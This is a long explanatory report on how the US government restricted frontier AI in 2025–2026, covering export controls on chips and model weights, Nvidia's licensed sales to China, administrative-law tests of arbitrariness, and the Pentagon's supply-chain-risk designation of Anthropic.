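# Government restrictions on frontier AI and the risk of arbitrary enforcement

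## How governments can restrict an AI model, and what makes enforcement arbitrary

Governments restrict frontier AI by limiting who may build, release, sell or use the most capable AI models. A company that builds such a model needs to know before release what the state will forbid, because it has to set a launch date, sign customers and rent computing power months ahead. A ban imposed after it has made those commitments costs it far more than one it could have planned around.

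In 2026, the US executive branch excluded one developer, Anthropic, from defence work, ordered the withdrawal of two AI models and asked for a say in releases. Officials did much of this through discretionary powers and under unpublished standards. President Donald Trump described his policy as "working collaboratively with the private sector" in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). But Noble and McSherry (2026), writing for the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, called the administration's approach "haphazard at best" in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not released its framework for AI models, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

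A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time, so which models qualify changes as the technology improves. Training produces a model's weights, the billions of numerical parameters that encode what it has learned and help determine how it responds to an input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access can still change the model, cut off a customer or withdraw the product. It loses that control once it publishes the weights, as *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out, and a government can no longer undo the release by ordering the company to do so. It is unclear whether weights count as speech under the US Constitution, but *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model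 Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any regime for licensing them should include free-speech protections either way.

### The tools

Governments have seven main tools for restricting an AI model. The tools differ in who can use them and how much legal authority each requires.

| Tool | Who wields it in the United States | Legal basis it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or other statutory duty | A regulator, once a legislature has empowered it | A statute |
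| Export control | The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security | The Export Control Reform Act and the regulations under it |
| Exclusion from procurement | The department that does the buying | Procurement law, including any findings it requires |
| Compulsion under the Defense Production Act | The President, acting through an agency | The Act, for a purpose within its definition of "national defense" |
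| Pre-release testing | A technical or security agency | The developer's consent, or a law that compels it |
| Voluntary agreement | The White House or an agency, with the companies | None |
| Informal request | Any official | None |

A licence is the most demanding of these, because nobody may release the product until an authority approves it. The Food and Drug Administration treats new medicines this way. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, floated the same treatment for AI models in 2026, according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The analogy is loose because a model, unlike a single compound with a known formula, behaves differently after further training, with different users, and when connected to other systems. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concludes that a full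 licensing regime would almost certainly need new legislation, though existing powers might achieve some of its aims. Two members of Congress released a 269-page draft bill in June 2026. Its main provisions include transparency reporting for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules*, a note by the law firm Spencer Fane.

The US government can already use export controls to restrict an AI model. The Bureau of Industry and Security can require a licence before an item leaves the country. It also administers "catch-all" controls, which can cover a model even if no rule mentions AI. CSET's *Don't Forget the Catch-All Basics* explains that, for more than 30 years, these controls have required exporters to withhold any American commodity, software or technology if they know that it would support work on a missile or a chemical,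 biological or nuclear weapon. The bureau can also write to a single company to say that it now needs a licence for a named item. This "is-informed letter" takes effect without a general published rule.

As a large customer, the government can put pressure on an AI developer by declining to buy its products. It can go further by designating the developer a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier's products from sensitive government systems. The Center for American Progress' *The White House Chapter* lists federal contracts, the Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers among the tools a President could apply to AI without new legislation.

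The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and gives the President powers over private industry for national defence. Its reach depends on the meaning of "national defense". The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, quotes a statutory definition that includes military and energy production, homeland security, space and "any directly related activity". President Joe Biden relied on the Act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). He directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing, or planning to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" to report their training plans, who held the model's weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws.

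Biden's order defined such a model largely by what it could do. To qualify, a model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A company and an official could disagree about whether a model met that definition, so the order also set numerical thresholds, which applied until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions. A developer had to report any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters had to report those with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second.

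Under Biden's AI order, companies had to inform the government but did not have to wait for permission. Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) nonetheless called the order "sweeping". The Washington Times (2024) reported that members of a House committee disagreed over whether Biden had abused his power, so the charge of executive overreach on AI predates the second Trump administration.

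Governments can use pre-release testing alone or as part of any of the other tools. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes earlier agreements that gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their public release. Those agreements did not cover every frontier developer or provide for telling the public about the tests.

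A voluntary agreement at least leaves a text that outsiders can read. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (October 2026) welcomed one such agreement, between the White House and some of the leading developers, as a path towards self-regulation. An informal request may leave no text. A company is free to refuse the request, but it knows that the government making it also grants export licences and awards contracts.

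### The legal sense of "arbitrary"

"Arbitrary" has a technical meaning in American courts. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute on how federal agencies make decisions, a court must set aside agency action that is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion" or otherwise unlawful. Justice White (1983) gave the leading account of this test in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*. In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered manufacturers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and officials expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 the manufacturers planned automatic belts for about 99% of them, mostly of a kind that owners could detach and leave off. The road-safety agency then scrapped the whole requirement because it could no longer count on a safety benefit that would justify the cost of about $1 billion.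 Insurers sued, and the Supreme Court held that the agency had not adequately explained its decision, since it could have considered requiring airbags if the belts were the problem.

White named four faults that will normally make a decision arbitrary and capricious:

1. The agency relied on factors that Congress did not mean it to consider.
2. It entirely overlooked an important aspect of the problem.
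3. It gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence it had.
4. Its explanation is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor expertise could account for it.

Judges apply this test narrowly. They may not replace the agency's policy with one they prefer, and they will uphold a badly written decision if they can make out the reasoning. But they may not supply a reason the agency never gave, which is a problem for a government that acts first and looks for its justification after it is sued. An agency that reverses an earlier rule must also give a reasoned analysis for the change. Bolinder (2026) argues that the court must first find the statute that authorises the agency to act and decide whether the agency stayed within it. In AI cases, this step may matter most, because officials are stretching powers that Congress wrote for other purposes.

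A separate rule on pretext, meaning a stated official reason that is not the real one, comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). The Secretary of Commerce had decided to ask about citizenship in the 2020 census, and said that the Justice Department needed the data to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had begun work on the question about a week after taking office, before the Justice Department asked for it, and they showed no sign that he was interested in voting rights. His policy director did not know why the Secretary wanted the question, but thought his job was to "find the best rationale". Commerce officials sought a request for the data from two other offices before the Secretary approached the Attorney General directly, and the letter the Justice Department eventually sent drew heavily on contributions from Commerce.

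The Court found the agency's choice reasonable on the evidence but sent the case back because the only reason the agency gave seemed "contrived". The vote was 5–4, according to SCOTUSblog's *Department of Commerce v. New York*. The rule is narrow. A judge may not reject a stated reason just because the agency also had unstated ones or was influenced by politics. A challenger who wants to investigate officials' motives beyond the documents the agency compiled needs a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour. Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, objected that the Court had never before struck down agency action on this ground, and warned that opponents of any policy can allege bad motives. After a finding of pretext, the agency may try again to adopt the policy with an honest explanation.

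Several kinds of AI restriction may escape these tests. Courts will not review a decision if the statute gives them no standard to judge it by, and one of the Supreme Court's examples is an intelligence agency's dismissal of an employee on national security grounds. Even when judges do review such decisions, they tend to defer to the executive's judgement. Pierce (2026), in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making*, notes that the Administrative Procedure Act does not apply to the President, who is not an "agency", and that by one count 137 statutes let the President act directly. Pierce wants courts to demand reasons from Presidents too, but concedes that the text of the Act gives little support even for the present test. The Supreme Court had last defined "arbitrary" in 1935, before Congress passed the Act, and under that definition the agency's lawyer only had to suggest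 a plausible theory. If the government makes an informal request, there may be no order for a court to set aside. Londono (2026), in *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, concludes that the government's power to sanction frontier developers "faces few clear limits".

### The rule-of-law sense and the economic sense

In 1689, John Locke contrasted standing laws that the people know with "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016), he worried that such decrees were unpredictable and left people with nothing to rely on, because the ruler was working things out as he went along. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller developed the idea into eight requirements in *The Morality of Law*, under the heading "Eight Ways to Fail to Make Law". Rules should be general, public, prospective, clear, free of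 contradiction, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should act as the rules say they will. The four that matter most for AI are that a rule applies to every developer in the same position, that developers can read it, that it exists before the conduct it punishes, and that officials apply it consistently.

A law can fail to be public even when officials apply it faultlessly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a law both guides citizens and instructs officials on what to do when citizens disobey. A secret law can still instruct officials. For example, an agency might apply a classified capability threshold with perfect consistency while every developer has to guess where it is.

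An order to one company does not automatically fail Fuller's test, because every legal system needs some orders for particular cases. Joseph Raz, another legal philosopher, asked only that "open and relatively stable general rules" guide how such orders are made. By Raz's standard, an is-informed letter is acceptable if a published rule lets a careful exporter anticipate it. Some scholars would ask for less. The administrative lawyer Kenneth Culp Davis thought it "absurd" to treat all official discretion as arbitrary, and Fuller himself accepted that general rules do not suit every task of government. A model with a dangerous ability that nobody foresaw could reasonably justify an exception.

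For a business, an outcome is arbitrary if the firm cannot predict it. Friedrich Hayek wanted government to act by "rules fixed and announced before-hand" so that people could plan their affairs around them. Montesquieu had warned earlier that owners lose their reasons to produce where the law does not secure their expectations. Pierce applies the point to American politics today. The federal government used to change its legal position before the Supreme Court about once every two years; a recent study counted as many as 20 changes in three years. Pierce thinks the country could do well under left-wing or right-wing rules, but badly if each new President may replace one set with the other. *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI* (Frazier, 2026) treats regulatory uncertainty as one of the few good reasons for new AI governance, where that uncertainty holds up important development.

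Enforcement can be arbitrary in one of these senses but not another. A government that reliably punished its critics would be predictable, and a company could avoid punishment by keeping quiet, yet lawyers and philosophers would both call the punishment arbitrary. Conversely, an agency may respond to a newly discovered flaw with a lawful and well-reasoned order that no firm could have foreseen. The kind of enforcement at issue in the American cases of 2026 is arbitrary in more than one sense. Officials act on grounds that are unpublished, shifting, pretextual or applied unequally between firms, so a developer cannot tell in advance what they will punish.

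The severity of a restriction does not determine whether it is arbitrary. Suppose a statute banned the release of any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Engineers estimate that figure by multiplying six by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters would exceed the limit if it were trained on 20 trillion tokens (1.2 × 10²⁶ operations) but not on 15 trillion (9 × 10²⁵). The ban would be harsh, and perhaps foolish, since computing power is only a rough guide to danger, but a developer could work out whether it applied before renting any chips. Now suppose that, with no statute in place, an official telephones one company to ask for a week's delay, gives no reason, and lets a rival release a similar model the same day. The delay does little harm, but neither company has learned anything about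 what will happen next time. Lenient decisions can be arbitrary too. The one that the Supreme Court rejected in *State Farm* would have saved carmakers about a billion dollars.

### From the 2023 order to the turn of 2026

Biden's reporting duty, with its threshold of 10²⁶ operations, lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 and three days later signed Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. A hands-off period followed, although the Commerce Department issued and then reversed export rules on chips and model weights during 2025. In December Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). In a passage quoted by the consultancy EY, it pledged that federal rules would be "minimally burdensome". Early in 2026 the Pentagon excluded Anthropic. On 2 June Trump signed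 Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine certain models before release. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's most significant step towards federal oversight of AI, though NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) stressed that it relied on cooperation and that regulation would have to come from Congress. The same month the government used export-control powers against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also reportedly asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, which HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) took as a sign of oversight by "informal coordination". According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch.

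## Export rules on chips and model weights: issued and reversed in 2025

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022, well before it tried to control a model. Restricting chips also limits frontier models, because training one takes so much arithmetic that only large numbers of specialised processors can finish it in a useful time. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these processors, sells one called the H200. Its peak speed is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and it might average 40% of that in a long training run. Over 100 days it would perform about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations, so a run of 10²⁶, the threshold in Biden's 2023 order, would need about 29,000 H200s. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to stay within the export limits for China, runs at less than a sixth of the speed, so the same run would need nearly 200,000 of them.

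A Chinese company can get around chip limits by renting processors in another country, buying smuggled ones or finding a way to train with fewer operations. It could also obtain the weights of a finished model and avoid the training run. A government that restricts chips therefore has a reason to control weights as well. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), large-scale computing power can train and run models that help an adversary develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation.

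### The AI Diffusion Rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department announced an export rule covering both chips and model weights (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework*, 2025). Lawyers call it the AI Diffusion Rule. Earlier controls had concentrated on China and other countries of concern, but this one required a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world, with some exceptions.

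*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), from an investment newsletter hostile to the rule, summarises its three tiers of countries. Close allies could buy chips freely, China and other embargoed countries remained barred, and more than 120 other countries faced national caps. The White House (2025) said that a government could double its cap, to as many as 100,000 of the most advanced chips then available, by aligning its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States. That many chips could carry out about three training runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

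The rule's other half contained what the law firm Steptoe called the first export controls on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed (unpublished) model if its training had used more than 10²⁶ operations. The control also covered some weights that companies produced abroad with American technology, but it did not cover open-weight models. Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected to the threshold in a public comment on the rule, formally titled the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and called the regulation "misguided". Still, a developer could work out in advance whether its model exceeded the threshold.

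Companies had less success predicting whether the rule would survive. In *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), published ten days after the inauguration, Gibson Dunn advised clients to start preparing for the rule and said the concerns behind it would continue to motivate Trump's officials. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Steptoe reports that the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, the bureau told its enforcement staff to ignore the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* noted that the replacement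 might become part of tariff negotiations.

The formal notice took 18 months, and in the meantime exporters could not tell how much of the law still applied. Since November 2023, the bureau had required a licence to send advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even to a subsidiary elsewhere. The law firm Hogan Lovells explained that the Diffusion Rule had moved this requirement to a different part of the regulations. When the bureau stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether the older requirement had lapsed too.

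The bureau said only on 31 May 2026 that the duty still applied. By then, Quartz (2026) reported, Chinese companies might already have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are more powerful than the H200, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. A spokesperson for the bureau said it was merely clarifying requirements "in place since 2023". But its guidance allowed genuine data-centre operators to keep using chips they already had "until further notice" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

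The control on weights remained in the regulations, unenforced, throughout those 18 months. So when the government used export powers against two Claude models in June 2026, the only published rule specifically about model weights was one that officials had promised not to enforce.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Trump's Commerce Department tightened export rules for Nvidia before loosening them. On 9 April 2025 the government told the company it now needed a licence to export its H20 chip to China. According to an Nvidia securities filing quoted by TipRanks, the requirement covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth (how fast it reads stored data) or interconnect bandwidth (how fast it exchanges data with other chips). Memory bandwidth largely determines how quickly a chip can run a finished model, and interconnect bandwidth matters when thousands of chips work together. The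 government said it was worried that H20s would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it told Nvidia that the requirement would last indefinitely.

Some evidence supported that worry. Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* quoted an outside group as saying that Tencent was already using H20s at a site where it trained a large AI model, and that this probably broke existing limits on chips in supercomputers. According to Fortune (2025), the restriction also covered the MI308, a chip from Nvidia's rival AMD, so the government did not single out Nvidia.

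Nvidia had little time to adjust. It warned investors of a $5.5 billion charge, and its shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading. It eventually booked $4.5 billion for excess stock and purchase commitments (NVIDIA, 2025), about as much as its H20 sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 27 April.

In mid-July 2025 Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of licences for the H20. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, linked the decision to negotiations over Chinese exports of rare-earth magnets. In August Trump disclosed that Nvidia would also have to pay the government 15% of its revenue from these sales. He said he had first asked for 20% and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. AMD agreed to pay the same share for the MI308. On quarterly sales of $4.6 billion, a 15% share would be $690 million.

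Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors later that month that officials expected the 15% but had not published a regulation requiring it. She still defended the trade, saying that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy" (Fortune, 2025).

Next, after a summit with Xi Jinping late in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. This time the Commerce Department published its terms, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had presumed they would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. Now they would consider each application on its merits if the chip had a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, according to the law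 firm Baker McKenzie.

Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. The H200 scores about 15,800 and the H20 about 2,400. The government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 because of the supercomputer risk, but nine months later it had opened a route to China for the H200, which scores more than six times as high.

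The safeguards in the January rule included a limit on shipments to China and Macau of 50% of the volume sold for use in the United States, and checks by the buyer to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely (Federal Register, 2026). An independent laboratory in the United States also had to test the chips. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, Nvidia had to bring the chips into the United States for testing, and the government collected a 25% tariff as they entered. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) says this arrangement "infuriated China hawks", who wanted to deny Chinese laboratories the computing power.

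Pressure on individual decisions continued after the criteria were published. Three people told The Information that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, pushed staff to speed up H200 approvals (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but China then restricted the imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, arrived only in August 2026, under China's own case-by-case licences.

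On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the previous quarter and was no longer shipping any. She did not explain why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). About 600,000 H200s were reportedly in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's approval.

### The rules in late 2026

Huang had resigned the week before, amid allegations about his relationship with the head of a company under investigation for smuggling Nvidia chips to China. On 16 November the bureau released a new rule, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called the first policy response to the scandal. The rule took effect three days later and formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the country caps and the control on weights.

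The new rule requires exporters to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that they know will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H200s. Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion to China. Companies headquartered in America are exempt if the exporter files reports.

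This was a large change. The bureau had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that export controls did not cover the sale of computing power over the internet, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. But the bureau published and explained its new position, invited comments for 60 days and gave existing data centres 90 days to obtain a licence.

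The process still had flaws. The rule took effect before anyone could comment, and Morrison Foerster found that it makes "contestable assertions" about whether some earlier data-centre arrangements were lawful, which could expose companies to liability for conduct they thought was allowed. Unusually, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Companies trying to predict the bureau's actions may therefore need to watch the Treasury and the council as well.

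### Policy change or arbitrary change

Critics argue that the government changed Nvidia's terms within months and then made them conditional on payment. The government's defenders reply that export policy is a tool of diplomacy and has to change as negotiations do. The Export Control Reform Act partly supports them, since it lets officials use export controls to further foreign policy as well as to protect national security. A government may reasonably accept some risk from H20 chips in exchange for magnets that its factories need, and it would weaken its position if it published in advance what it was willing to concede.

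That defence can account for the July reversal, although officials never publicly explained what had become of the supercomputer risk they had cited in April. It does not account for the 15% share of the price that the US Treasury was to receive, because an American company was to pay it and China conceded nothing. The payment also did not make the chips any less useful in a Chinese supercomputer. If that risk no longer existed, the government had no security ground for making a licence depend on payment. Trump candidly described the payment as something the country should get in return for releasing the chips, but that has nothing to do with the reason the government gave for requiring the licence.

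The payment may also be unconstitutional, because the Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court struck down a harbour charge on exports because the government based it on the value of the cargo rather than on the port services the exporter used. A percentage of revenue is likewise based on the value of the goods. The Export Control Reform Act separately forbids the government to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The government could answer that Nvidia agreed to pay and that a voluntary payment is not a tax, but Nvidia could not sell the chips without the licence. The 25% charge on the H200 avoids the constitutional problem at least in form, because it is a tariff on imports, which the Constitution allows. A challenger could still argue that it is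 in substance an export tax, because the chips enter the country only on their way to China.

Such a case has no obvious plaintiff. Nvidia had little reason to challenge an arrangement that reopened a market worth billions of dollars. Congress also exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the usual arbitrary-and-capricious review.

The new administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule because it openly disagreed with its predecessor about how to treat allies. Any government may change policy for that reason, even if companies have already spent money preparing. But it was wrong to suspend the rule by press release and leave exporters guessing for a year about which older duties still applied. The January 2026 policy on the H200 was more permissive than many in Congress wanted, but exporters could read its criteria. The 15% share was the worst in this respect, because the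 government bargained over the figure with a chief executive and never published a rule that would have let other chipmakers work out what they would have to pay.

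## The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic in early 2026

Unlike Nvidia's dispute with the government over sales to China, Anthropic's was over sales to the government itself, which already has wide freedom to choose its suppliers. The facts come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and neither side disputes most of them.

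### From partnership to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had access to Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. A Pentagon security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work. In July 2025 Anthropic announced that the Pentagon had awarded it a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes.

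Anthropic's terms of use for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of stopping a prohibited use.

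The administration also set conditions on the models it bought. In the same month as the Anthropic agreement, Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models that were truthful and ideologically neutral. It gave diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that developers should not build in. A supplier that broke these terms and failed to fix the problem could lose its contract and have to pay for the model's removal. But the order had no test for neutrality and left the details to the White House budget office. A developer that had trained its model to refuse to write racial insults could not tell from the order whether officials would call that a safeguard or an ideology. By early 2026 officials were also calling safety restrictions "woke". Angelo (2026), in *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic*,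 quotes a January speech in which Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, promised that his department's AI "will not be woke".

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law had not been written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

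The two sides remember one of these exchanges differently. Michael told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. He took this as a demand for an approval role in military operations. The court described it as an offer to allow exceptions. *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Michael also asked Amodei that month about a hypothetical hypersonic missile attack on the United States, and that Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

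On 9 January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. This was the least arbitrary step in the dispute, because the memorandum covered all suppliers and each could read it and decide whether to accept the clause. If the Pentagon had then only stopped buying from Anthropic, the company would have had little to complain about. Anthropic has said in court that it does not challenge the Pentagon's right to choose its contractors.

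The dispute became public. Amodei published a long essay in January that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers reported on the talks. Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive who was there, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other vendors had never raised them. Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. AP's *Hegseth warns Anthropic to let the military use company's AI tech* (2026) reported the deadline the same day.

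These two threats are hard to reconcile. A supply-chain designation implies that a company's products endanger military systems, whereas compulsion under the Act would have implied that Claude was essential to national security. The threats make some sense as bargaining, since the Pentagon wanted either an unrestricted Claude or none at all. But an official who really feared that Anthropic would sabotage its model would hardly want to force the company to supply it.

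Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He also noted that Anthropic had been the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks.

### Three measures with different reach

On Truth Social at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". He ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that Anthropic had given "a master class in arrogance and betrayal". He directed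 his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do business with it. The formal determination followed on 3 March.

| Measure | Who had to comply | What it barred | Legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's order of 27 February | Every federal agency | All use of Anthropic's technology | The post cited none |
| Hegseth's order to contractors of 27 February | Every company doing business with the US military | All commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defence | None, as the government later conceded |
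| The designation of 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | Anthropic's products in Pentagon purchases and in work on Pentagon contracts | Two statutes on supply-chain risk |

Hegseth's order to contractors was the broadest measure. Nvidia, for example, supplies the military and also sells Anthropic chips that Anthropic needs to survive. Taken literally, the order would have ended those sales, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that most legal experts thought the statute did not support such a ban. Anthropic told customers that a designation could legally affect only the use of Claude on Pentagon contracts, and Amodei said the formal notice was indeed narrower than Hegseth's post, Fortune (2026) reported on 6 March.

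Contractors still could not safely ignore the post, which Hegseth never withdrew. Government lawyers argued that nobody should read it literally, because he had no power to issue such an order, but they would not agree to a court order blocking it. The Pentagon could have enforced the ban without any announcement by awarding future contracts to other companies. Several law firms suggested that contractors reconsider their dealings with Anthropic.

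The Pentagon made the designation under two statutes. Congress passed the first, now section 3252 of Title 10, in 2010 to protect national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, military command and weapons. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage such a system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it. Before using the statute, the Secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.

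The second statute, section 4713 of Title 41, dates from 2018. It covers a wider range of information technology and normally gives the company notice and 30 days to respond. Hegseth used an exception for urgent national security needs. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) objects that the Pentagon had known about the company's restrictions for more than a year and planned to keep using Claude for up to six months. The brief also says that, as far as Anthropic knows, the government had never used this section against anyone. A designation under it can lead to exclusion from the whole federal government, so the legal difference between the Pentagon's measure and Trump's could shrink.

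### The four-page memorandum

Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, and Michael wrote the risk assessment for it by the following Monday, 2 March. His four-page memorandum contains the government's entire analysis. The Pentagon also had a contractor's background report on Anthropic from 26 February, but the court found no evidence in it of the risks that Michael described. Pentagon regulations assign this kind of assessment to the Under Secretary for Intelligence. Michael, who was still negotiating with Anthropic, said that reorganisations in 2025 had made his office responsible for assessments involving AI.

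His argument was partly technical. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought someone had crossed one of its red lines. The model might also "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. The Pentagon would then be relying on a "black box" controlled by a hostile party.

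The rest concerned Anthropic's behaviour. Michael wrote that a "potentially manageable" disagreement had escalated into an unacceptable threat. He said the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, rose again when it asked for an approval role, and rose further when it used the talks for public relations and became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Finally, he accused Anthropic's leaders of questioning the use of Claude during active military operations, referring to a remark that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made to a software vendor. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

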